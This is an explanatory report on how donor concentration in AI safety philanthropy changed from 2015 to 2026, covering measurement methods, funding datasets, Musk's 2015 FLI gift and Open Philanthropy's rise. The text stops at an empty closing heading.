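# How donor concentration in AI safety philanthropy changed, 2015 to 2026

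## How a donor's share of AI safety funding is measured

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Outside the AI companies, the field has depended largely on philanthropy, and since 2015 a handful of donors have supplied most of the money. Each donor's share depends on the year and the method of counting.

Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2015. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures. It funds most of the grants made by Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn long funded the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes, and Moskovitz began funding them too in 2026. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum,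 made very large gifts of cryptocurrency in 2021. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable offshoot of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, made grants for a few months in 2022 until the exchange went bankrupt. Newer sources include Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors; the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic; the pooled fund Astralis; and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

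AI safety philanthropy means gifts and grants to people and organizations working on AI safety. It excludes government programs, investments and the research budgets of AI companies. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of funders kept by Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, reports one example of such investments, the stakes that Coefficient Giving takes in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. Company research budgets would be hard to include anyway, because outsiders can only guess at them. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (McAleese, 2023) estimates company spending on safety at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, by multiplying the likely size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Conjecture by twice the median salary. It puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2023 at about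 $46 million, so including such a large and uncertain company figure would obscure most real changes among donors.

### Three measures of concentration

If donor *i* gave *g*ᵢ in a year and all donors together gave *G*, the donor's share is *s*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ / *G*. The largest-donor share is the biggest of these shares, and the top-two share is the sum of the biggest two. The Herfindahl index, which economists also use to measure market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares of all donors, *H* = Σ *s*ᵢ². It ranges from near 0, with many small donors, to 1, with a single donor.

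If three hypothetical donors give $60 million, $30 million and $10 million, the largest-donor share is 60% and the top-two share is 90%. The Herfindahl index is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same concentration, which here is 1 / 0.46, or about 2.2.

The three measures can respond differently to the same change. If thirty people giving $1 million each replaced the second donor, the largest-donor share would still be 60%, but the top-two share would fall to 70% and the index to 0.37. Small donors barely affect the index because it squares each share, so a donor with 1% of the total adds only 0.0001. Omitting a hundred tiny gifts from a dataset therefore introduces little error, but omitting a single large donor can make all three measures badly wrong.

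### Counting choices that move the result

Suppose that $30 million of the first donor's $60 million is a three-year grant. Counting the full grant in the year of the award leaves the donor's share at 60%. Spreading it evenly, at $10 million a year, reduces the donor's total for that year to $40 million and everyone's total to $80 million. The largest-donor share then falls to 50% and the index falls from 0.46 to 0.41, even though the donors gave the same amount.

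Large donors often make multi-year grants. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant of $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, runs over five years, so it can be counted as either $11 million in 2021 or $2.2 million a year. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million in September 2026 "over three to seven years", which Manifund converts to between €7 million and €17 million a year. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) cautions that organizations account for multi-year grants differently, so two published totals for the same year may not be comparable. Counting a grant in the year it was awarded shows what donors decided, but makes their shares swing from year to year. Spreading it over its term shows what recipients had available to spend, but requires a payment schedule, which grantmakers seldom publish.

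A donor's share also depends on whether one counts commitments, the money a donor promises, or disbursements, the money that reaches the recipient. Manifund cites an *Inside Philanthropy* report of September 29, 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programs and had paid out nearly $200 million. The distinction matters even more for the FTX Future Fund, because recipients had to return many late grants after the bankruptcy. McAleese therefore left out everything after August 1, 2022 and estimated about $32 million in AI safety grants up to that point, adding that the figure could be too high if the fund never paid some of them.

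A fund-level share credits a grant to the organization that makes it, while a donor-level share credits it to the person or household whose money it is, across every fund they use. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) listed a grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as $221,000 from Tallinn and $328,000 from Moskovitz. At fund level, all $549,000 counts as SFF's. At donor level, the $328,000 is added to Moskovitz's giving through Coefficient Giving, so SFF is partly another channel for the biggest donor's money rather than an entirely separate funder.

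A fund-level share can also rise without a rise in the donor-level share. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* described Good Ventures as "our main funder" and announced a shift toward supporting other donors. Every outside dollar that passes through the organization, now Coefficient Giving, raises its fund-level share, while the donor-level share of Moskovitz and Tuna stays the same or falls.

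Money can be counted twice when one funder gives to another that then picks the final recipients, a practice called regranting. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for years the main source of small grants to individual researchers, got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022, according to McAleese. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and began making its own grants at scale in 2026. A combined total for Coefficient Giving and BlueDot has to subtract whatever part of BlueDot's grants came from Coefficient Giving.

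A donor's measured share depends on when the data are read, because grantmakers publish grants months after making them and sometimes change the date or category of old ones. In the two weeks to October 1, 2026, Manifund saw the 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's GCR Opportunities Fund (for work on global catastrophic risks) fall from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Usually, though, the latest year's total is too low at first because some grants haven't been published yet. This understates the largest donor's share when that donor publishes more slowly than the rest.

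### Farquhar's spending estimates, 2014 to 2017

Sebastian Farquhar, then connected with the Centre for Effective Altruism, compiled the earliest dataset, which appeared in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He added up the budgets of organizations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and found $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. He forecast $10.5 million for 2017, which he called "a very loose guess".

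Farquhar tried to count money in the year the work it funded took place. He had no project spending records for the research grants that FLI awarded in 2015, so he assumed that each project spent none of its grant in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. A donor whose gift dominated the 2015 awards therefore accounts for very little of his total for that year.

He mostly categorized spending by the organization that did the work rather than by who paid for it. For example, he listed a research center at Oxford under its host, the Future of Humanity Institute, although Musk and Open Philanthropy had paid for it through FLI. His totals also include company researchers at roughly $300,000 each, including overheads and computing. DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together account for about $1.6 million of the 2016 total, or 24%, and removing them leaves close to $5.0 million. The total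 without these companies can serve as the denominator for 2014 to 2016, provided that the numerator comes from the donors' own gifts and grant lists and counts money at the same point in time. It still includes any government or university money that the nonprofit and academic groups received.

### McAleese's grant totals, up to 2024

McAleese calculated annual totals from the main funders' grant databases and published them with a supporting spreadsheet, first in 2023 and again in January 2025 with figures for 2024. He defined AI safety narrowly, as research aimed at risks from advanced AI, and excluded work on privacy, fairness, jobs and disinformation. He counted Open Philanthropy's grants in full in the year of the award and subtracted its gifts to the LTFF to avoid double counting. His chart covers 2014 to 2024, which makes it the most useful single series for the middle of the period.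 It omits the cryptocurrency that FLI received in 2021, which he valued at $665 million.

He gave a full breakdown by source for 2024. The last two columns below show each source's share, calculated with and without the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency.

| Source of grants in 2024 | Amount | Share of $111.2m | Share of $101.2m, without NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6m | 57.2% | 62.8% |
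| SFF | $13.2m | 11.9% | 13.0% |
| NSF | $10.0m | 9.0% | n/a |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9m | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| FLI | $5.0m | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| LTFF | $4.0m | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| AI Safety Fund | $3.0m | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Manifund | $1.5m | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Other | $1.0m | 0.9% | 1.0% |

If each row counts as one donor, removing the government money raises the largest-donor share from 57.2% to 62.8%, the top-two share from 69.1% to 75.9% and the Herfindahl index from 0.36 to 0.43. These figures still include the Superalignment grants and the AI Safety Fund, a pool set up by an association of AI companies, because that money went to outside researchers. Removing them too would raise the largest-donor share to 72% ($63.6 million out of $88.3 million). The NSF row is not entirely government money, since $5 million of the program's planned $20 million came from Open Philanthropy.

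Several of these entries are less precise than they look. McAleese inferred the FLI figure from the programs it had announced, because FLI had not yet published a list of its 2024 grants. For SFF, he judged that $13.2 million of $19.86 million went to AI safety, but SFF's website now puts its 2024 total at $41 million, as Manifund reports, about twice the total he used. If the same two-thirds of that larger total went to AI safety, SFF's row would rise to about $27 million and Open Philanthropy's share without the NSF would drop from 63% to 55%. Two other corrections would raise that share. Open Philanthropy's $63.6 million dates from January 2025, when late grants were probably still missing, and a donor-level count would move part of the LTFF's $4 million to Good Ventures. At the 2022 proportion, that part would be $1.6 million, which adds less than two percentage points. The 2024 share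 is therefore best given as a range, from the mid-50s to the high 60s in percent.

McAleese's post also includes an earlier projection for 2024, compiled by a reader, that shows how much a donor's share can depend on which funding is counted. It put Open Philanthropy at $80 million out of $189 million, or 42%. Excluding the $20 million for a British government taskforce, $30 million for AI companies and $5 million for the NSF raises that share to 60%. The projection also put FLI's giving at $30 million, six times McAleese's later estimate.

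### The wider effective altruism series, 2012 to 2025

Several of the main AI safety donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. *Historical EA funding data* (Maule, 2022) combined the public grant records of the movement's funders and found $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. It groups AI safety with work on pandemics and nuclear war in a broad category for long-term and catastrophic risks. The 2022 figures are partly projections because Open Philanthropy had published its grants only up to about June. Maule estimated its full-year total by dividing by 0.49, the fraction of its grants that had fallen in the first half of earlier years.

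Classifying each grant by a single label can distort a donor's share. In the comments below the post, one reader used Open Philanthropy's downloaded data, found a single AI grant of $1.8 million in 2022, and concluded that the FTX Future Fund, with $20 million, had given roughly ten times as much. Maule replied that the download kept only one label per grant. The reader had therefore missed an AI grant of more than $13 million from March 2022, which was labeled "Longtermism". Including that grant lowers the Future Fund's share of the two funders' combined total from 92% to 57% or slightly less.

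A November 2025 update extended the series to that year and converted the amounts to 2025 dollars. The update's first version suggested that giving across the movement had declined since 2022. That conclusion no longer held after more funders were added, along with Open Philanthropy grants that were not yet published and may have made up half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The series can show whether money moved toward or away from catastrophic risks as a whole, but it is at best a cross-check on a donor's share of AI safety funding.

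### Trace and the Funder Bulletin, 2026

Manifund built Trace, a public database of individual grants, and released it in August 2026. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database then covered $2.8 billion in AI safety funding across more than 4,500 grants and 700 funders. By November 1, it covered $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants. The growth came from both new grants and older grants that the compilers had just found, so a donor's share calculated from Trace should be reported with the date the data was downloaded.

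Trace has the widest coverage of the datasets. Manifund draws on Coefficient Giving, SFF, FLI, Tallinn's own list of donations, an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website and the tax returns of American nonprofits, and offers the data as a single file. Its dated grants go back to 2007, so it could in principle support estimates for every year from 2015 on. However, AI assigned most of the cause labels, and they may be inaccurate. Where a funder publishes nothing, the compilers enter a lump sum and mark it as an estimate. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pool for urgent grants, itemized records make up only 9% of the $47 million in the database. Trace lists $25.0 million for that fund in 2026, whereas the Bulletin forecasts $40 million based on private communications. Trace also covers both original donors and regranting funds, so adding up all its entries can count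 the same money twice.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* is a table with one row per funder, giving 2025 donations and expected 2026 donations. Manifund acknowledges that rows overlap and that many numbers are "best guesses based on public info". SFF's 2025 figure comes from its published recommendations and Longview's $60 million from a staff member's post, while Astralis has no 2025 figure. Definitions also change between editions. In the first edition, Manifund's own row listed 234 grants for 2025. In the November edition, it lists 144 distinct projects for the same $6 million.

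Whole-fund totals include money for other causes. The Bulletin counts all of SFF's $35 million for 2025, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted the 89 recommended organizations by their websites and attributed about 86% of the money, or roughly $30 million, to AI. The Bulletin's 2026 figures are less reliable because they mix completed rounds with plans. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that no longer exists, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is an allocation for catastrophic risks of every kind. The Bulletin's data can therefore support an approximate share for 2025 but only a projection for 2026.

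Even for 2025, published totals for the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, differ. Its public database shows $324.3 million from its main AI fund. In September 2026 the organization put its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million. Manifund adds the whole GCR Opportunities Fund to the main AI fund and gets $409.3 million, 26% more than the database figure.

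## Elon Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute, 2015 to 2016

Before Musk's gift, two institutes did almost all the work in AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the mathematics of aligning AI with human interests, accounted for about $0.95 million of the $1.75 million that Farquhar counted for 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center at Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, accounted for the other $0.80 million. Farquhar wrote for AI Impacts that more than 50 organizations had AI safety programs by 2016. The table lists separately his rough estimates for safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain.

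| Year | Farquhar's total | Company researchers | Total without companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | $0 | $1.75m |
| 2015 | $3.28m | $0.70m | $2.58m |
| 2016 | $6.56m | $1.60m | $4.96m |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5m | $2.1m | $8.4m |

AI safety spending nearly doubled in 2015, but very little of the increase came from Musk's gift. MIRI's budget grew by $0.70 million that year, and company researchers added another $0.70 million. The gift had more effect in 2016, when work under the FLI grants made up about nine-tenths of the growth outside companies.

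### Who paid for the two institutes

MIRI depended on gifts from individuals. It raised $1,237,557 in 2014, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave $104,822 of that, or 8%, down from $526,316 the year before. Over MIRI's history, the investor Peter Thiel's foundation has given $1,627,000 and Jaan Tallinn has given $1,631,447, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which doesn't break these totals down by year.

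Thiel stopped giving to MIRI in 2015, according to *2015 in review* (Malo 2016). MIRI's contributions still rose 28% that year to $1,584,109, helped by $219,000 from an anonymous donor and $166,943 from FLI's new grants program.

FHI's funders were more varied. Oxford University's Martin School paid to set it up in 2005. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of that support, while the school's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015. Wikipedia's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists the insurer Amlin, Musk, the European Research Council, FLI and the Leverhulme Trust (a British research charity) among FHI's largest research funders. Fortune (2020) describes Tallinn as a prominent donor too. Some of the money was corporate or public, and none of these sources gives annual amounts.

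The largest donor's share for 2014 is therefore unknown. It was probably below 50%, because a donor would have had to cover nearly all of one institute's budget to reach that level, and both institutes had several funders.

### From a pledge to 37 grants

In January 2015, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, which Tallinn paid for. It also issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. Many leading AI researchers signed the letter, and Musk cited their agreement when he pledged $10 million. Most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to the January 15 announcement by CSER (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

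FLI first offered $6 million of Musk's $10 million through a request for proposals. Musk required FLI to pay out that sum over three years, at $2 million a year. Nearly 300 teams applied. They asked for $105 million in total, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), or about fifteen times what FLI eventually awarded.

Open Philanthropy had named AI risk a priority in March 2015, and its first AI safety grant supported this program. Program officer Howie Lempel reviewed the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and now the chief executive of Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave several promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. It settled on $1,186,000 after the review panel met in late June, and Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* grant record dates the award to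 August.

Open Philanthropy's grant also solved a scheduling problem. A one-year project could use only the first year's portion of Musk's money, so funding many short projects would have left the later portions unused. The grant let FLI fund short projects anyway, and Lempel helped restructure the budgets of about ten other projects to fit the three-year rule.

On July 1, 2015, FLI's president announced about $7 million in awards over three years to 37 teams (Tegmark, 2015, *And the winners are…*). The largest award was $1.5 million for an AI strategy center under Bostrom. The University of Oxford described this award as a £1 million grant to FHI and CSER (*Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). The other 36 awards averaged about $145,000. FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's program later, on whichever areas looked most promising (Kumar, 2015,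 *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

### Each donor's share of the round

Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1.186 million add up to $7.186 million. Musk's share was 83.5% and Open Philanthropy's was 16.5%. With two donors, the top-two share is 100%, and the Herfindahl index is 0.835² + 0.165², or about 0.72.

FLI's own totals for the round are slightly lower. Its annual report gives $7.1 million, but the 37 recommended grants listed there sum to $6,704,830, and its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. If Open Philanthropy contributed the same amount in each case and Musk supplied the rest, his share stays between 82% and 84%, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

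Open Philanthropy had more influence on the selection than its sixth of the money suggests. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimated that about eight of the 37 projects, or 22%, had been below the funding cutoff before Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. FLI might have funded some of those anyway by shrinking other grants. Amodei also sat on the review panel and pressed for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of them won grants.

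### When to count Musk's money

Calculating Musk's share of funding for the whole field in 2015 requires an estimate of what everyone else gave. MIRI received $1.42 million in contributions, excluding the FLI grants to avoid counting them twice. Farquhar put FHI's budget at $0.80 million, excluding the new strategy center. Adding these to Musk's pledge and Open Philanthropy's grant gives $10.0 million + $1.19 million + $1.42 million + $0.80 million = $13.4 million. Musk's share is 75%, the top-two share is 83% and the Herfindahl index is about 0.57.

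The result changes greatly if the same gift counts at a later stage:

| Musk's money counts when | Musk, 2015 | All sources, 2015 | Musk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| he pledges it | $10.0m | $13.4m | 75% |
| FLI awards it | $6.0m | $9.4m | 64% |
| FLI pays it to researchers | $2.0m | $4.8m | 42% |
| researchers spend it | $0.1m | $2.6m | 4% |

For the third row, FLI's annual report lists $2.9 million in spending for 2015, of which 89%, or about $2.6 million, went to research grants. Subtracting Musk's yearly $2 million leaves about $0.6 million for Open Philanthropy. FLI made its grants through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that holds a donor's money until its managers grant it to recipients. "Paid" could therefore also refer to when Musk's contribution entered that account, which may have been well before researchers received anything.

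The last row uses Farquhar's totals excluding companies. His schedule shows no spending by FLI's grantees in 2015, but he tracked the Oxford strategy center separately and put its spending at $0.13 million. If Musk supplied 83% of every grant, he funded $0.11 million of that. The largest donor's share for 2015 is unknown with these totals because nobody has published how much each of FHI's funders gave.

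Musk's share then peaks in 2016 instead. Farquhar counted about $4.9 million in FLI grants, excluding the strategy center. Under Farquhar's schedule, 37% of that, or $1.8 million, falls in 2016, and the center's $0.5 million brings the total to $2.3 million. Musk's 83% of the total is $1.9 million, or 39% of the $4.96 million spent outside companies, which probably made him the year's largest donor. In 2017, the schedule has 31% of the grants, or $1.5 million, and the center adds another $0.5 million. Musk's part is $1.7 million, or 20% of the $8.4 million forecast for that year.

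The share peaks in 2015 when measured by pledges and in 2016 when measured by spending, and the spending peak is about half as high. The spending figures use an average schedule that Farquhar did not expect to fit individual grants.

The 75% also depends on what counts as AI safety. Adding all of FLI's spending on conferences, outreach and other activities, about $0.3 million, lowers it only to 73%. In December 2015, the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million, about $15 million at the time, to start a center on the opportunities and risks of AI (Oxford Martin School, *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*, 2015). Counting that whole grant would cut Musk's share to 35% and make Leverhulme the largest donor, at 53%. But Farquhar included only the center's program on value alignment and policy, at $50,000 for 2016 and $500,000 for 2017. Leverhulme would have given more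 than Musk only if more than two-thirds of its grant counts as AI safety.

### What Musk gave afterwards

Musk did not become a regular funder of the field. By February 2017, FLI had announced a second round of grants, and Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000, mainly to organize a request for technical research proposals. Musk's next reported gift to FLI came in 2021, when his foundation gave $4 million. That was 2.5% of the roughly $160 million the foundation gave to nonprofits that year, according to *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022). The gift matches the amount FLI had held back in 2015, but VICE World News lists it separately from the original $10 million. It was far smaller than the $665 million in cryptocurrency that FLI received the same year.

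His larger gifts went to OpenAI, which he helped found as a nonprofit in December 2015. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contributions at $38 million, and AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al* dates them to between 2016 and 2020. But Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that OpenAI, in its launch announcement, said he would eventually give as much as $1 billion.

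Most of OpenAI's work was general AI research, and Farquhar estimated that it spent only $0.45 million on safety in 2016. If all of Musk's gifts to OpenAI were counted as safety funding and spread evenly over five years, they would add $7.6 million a year to both his giving and the total. His 2016 share would then rise from 39% to 76% ($9.5 million out of $12.6 million).

Musk's later giving mostly went elsewhere. In 2022 his foundation sent 62% of its grants, nearly $100 million, to a nonprofit he controls that is planning a school and university, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Elon Musk Sent Most of His Charitable Dollars in 2022*. FLI now has a policy of refusing donations from AI companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI, according to its *Finances*.

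## Open Philanthropy becomes the dominant donor, 2016 to 2021

Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the 2015 grant round that Musk's gift started. Two years later, it made a single grant four times the size of that round. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, so the couple's share of AI safety funding as donors from 2016 to 2021 is close to Open Philanthropy's share as a fund.

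The change began in early 2016, when Open Philanthropy decided to make AI risk a major priority for the year. It then started planning an academic center with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. It awarded $5,555,550 over five years to the new Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which announced the grant on August 29 (CHAI, 2016).

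Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Open Philanthropy's grant made up 72% of the total from the four funders. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy decided the size of its grant without waiting for the result. It knew of no other funder who would consider giving the center substantial money soon.

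The grant averaged $1.1 million a year. That was more than half of the $1.5 million to $2 million Russell expected to spend in the first year, but a sixth of the $7 million a year he hoped to reach. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates the renewal to January 2021. It was for $11,955,246 over another five years, or $2.4 million a year. Open Philanthropy revised that amount in April 2024, so older grant lists may show a different one.

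Support for the two older institutes also grew. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, when it had strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda, and awarded another $3.75 million in October 2017, spread over three years. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years. The two later grants together provided about $2.6 million for 2019, well above the $1.58 million MIRI raised from all contributors in 2015. FHI received $1,995,425 in March 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017).

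### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had first asked only about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member oversaw its safety and governance work.

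Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI and comparatively little from the money. It thought AI able to transform the world might arrive within 20 years and that, if it did, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organizations working only on risk. It also expected that being close to the research would help it judge which safety work to fund elsewhere. Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

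It is debatable whether the OpenAI grant was AI safety funding, because OpenAI mostly did general AI research. The first $10 million installment was larger than the $8.4 million Farquhar forecast for all AI safety work outside companies in 2017.

Open Philanthropy was usually reluctant to provide too large a share of any organization's budget. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget because OpenAI had other large sources of money. Open Philanthropy added that this was "less true of other grantees in this space to date".

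### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended an even larger grant, $55 million over five years, to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank at Georgetown University. CSET advises policymakers on technology and national security. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence community's research agency. Helen Toner, its director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

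Open Philanthropy justified the grant by arguing that governments would increasingly intervene in AI and would do it badly without good advice. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it worried that security officials concentrated on technological superiority and paid too little attention to accidents and arms races. It also acknowledged that a prominent new center might draw regulators to AI too early. The grant was so large partly because a new center needs a long commitment.

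CSET received another $8 million from Open Philanthropy in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years in August, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The three grants total $101.9 million. This is consistent with CSET's own announcement, where it described Open Philanthropy as its main funder and put its total funds for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. However, CSET put the latest increase at $42 million, about $3 million more than the August grant.

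CSET had other supporters, including Georgetown itself and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large California grantmaker. Hewlett granted $2 million over 24 months from November 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity, according to its *Georgetown University* grant record. That is $1 million a year, compared with $11 million a year from Open Philanthropy's first grant.

Open Philanthropy filed all its CSET grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so a count that follows its categories will include them, but one limited to technical research on AI safety will not. CSET also studies other emerging technologies, so some of its budget falls outside even a broad definition of the field.

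### Yearly totals

The grants named so far and three smaller ones give minimum totals for four of the six years. The smaller ones are a 2019 grant of $200,000 over two years from Open Philanthropy to CHAI and two grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires researchers and other staff to work with university groups. In the right-hand column, each multi-year grant is divided equally among the years of its term, starting with the year of the award. Grants with no known term are counted in full in the year of the award.

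| Year | Awards counted in full | Awards spread over their terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6.1m | $1.6m |
| 2017 | $36.1m | $14.8m |
| 2018 | unknown | at least $12.4m |
| 2019 | $58.6m | $25.1m |
| 2020 | unknown | at least $13.9m |
| 2021 | $58.9m | $34.4m |

The true totals are higher in every year because Open Philanthropy also made other AI grants. In 2018, for example, it began a yearly fellowship program for AI researchers, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. The table also leaves out $100,000 in general support that Open Philanthropy gave FLI in 2016, because well under half of FLI's planned budget for that year was for AI.

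CSET and OpenAI received $132 million of the $160 million in the middle column, or 83%. In a fuller list, McAleese counted about $336 million in Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2017. The average grant was $1.67 million, which implies about 200 grants, but the median was $257,000. If every grant had been the median size, the total would have been only $52 million. The OpenAI grant and the three CSET grants are about 2% of the 200 and, if McAleese's total includes them, 39% of the money.

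That pattern is typical of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the amounts follow a bell curve and a few amounts are very large. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants done as a work trial at the research group Epoch, found that grant sizes could well be lognormal. A lognormal distribution with McAleese's average and median would put about 45% of the money in the largest 2% of grants, close to the actual 39%.

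In the same analysis, a straight line fitted to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021 showed grantmaking rising by $9.3 million a year in 2020 dollars. The line explained only 42% of the variation, and a rise that steep could have come about by chance (*p* = 0.11). The published standard error implies that the yearly totals typically differed from the line by about $26 million, almost three times the annual rise. A donor's share for any one year therefore depends heavily on whether a large grant fell in that year.

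### The 80,000 Hours estimate for 2019

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people in effective altruism. Its *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) puts funding for AI risk at $40 million in 2019, about a tenth of the movement's $416 million. The $40 million is mostly an average of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, so it can be lower than the $58.6 million that Open Philanthropy alone awarded in 2019. Because the estimate uses much of the same data as the table above, agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

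The estimate helps put an upper limit on what everyone else gave. Open Philanthropy's listed awards average $31.6 million a year over the three years, or 79% of the $40 million, which leaves $8.4 million a year for its unlisted AI grants and all other donors combined. The 79% is approximate because the estimate included unspecified "minor adjustments" to Open Philanthropy's figures. The estimate covers donors within effective altruism and may miss others, such as Hewlett.

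80,000 Hours averaged spending over three years because many of Open Philanthropy's grants lasted at least that long, but this only partly corrected for grant length. CSET's $55 million was meant to last until the end of 2023, yet a three-year average assigns $18.3 million of it to each year from 2017 to 2019, and CSET didn't exist in the first two. If the listed grants are spread over their actual terms, they average $17.4 million a year for 2017 to 2019 instead of $31.6 million. The $40 million total then falls to about $26 million, and Open Philanthropy's share falls from 79% to 67%.

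### Other donors before 2021

MIRI still had many individual donors. Cryptocurrency prices soared in 2017, and several people who had become rich from them gave to MIRI, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. Such donors weren't entirely new, as Jed McCaleb had been giving to MIRI since at least 2013. The amounts they gave are unknown, so their 2017 total can't be compared with the $1.25 million a year that MIRI was getting from its new Open Philanthropy grant.

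Jaan Tallinn began giving through BERI in 2017. BERI ran a grants program with his money, expanded it in 2018 and handed it to the new Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019. The amount he gave in each of these years is unknown.

Open Philanthropy funded BERI's own work. It gave BERI $403,890 in July 2017, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*. In 2019 it gave $705,000 over two years, partly to pay machine learning researchers whom BERI had hired to work with CHAI. In a count by original donor, the grants BERI made with Tallinn's money are Tallinn's, and the support for its work with CHAI is Moskovitz and Tuna's. Treating BERI as a single independent donor would hide both sources.

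The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also opened in 2017. At first, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy chose its grants alone. A committee replaced him in 2018 and made grants more regularly. By 2020 the fund was shifting its grants toward individuals, while Open Philanthropy and SFF concentrated on established organizations.

In 2022, Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the LTFF's money, and direct donations supplied about half. The split for 2017 to 2021 is unknown, but it can hardly affect donors' shares of the field's funding, because the LTFF's AI grants from 2017 to 2023 totaled only about $10 million, less than CHAI's 2021 renewal. If Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% throughout, crediting that money to Moskovitz and Tuna would shift only about $0.6 million a year.

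Open Philanthropy's influence on the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) went beyond its contributions. Asya Bergal became the LTFF's chair in March 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy's staff a month later. An applicant rejected by one could therefore encounter some of the same people at the other. Measures of donors' shares don't capture this overlap.

### Was it a near-monopoly?

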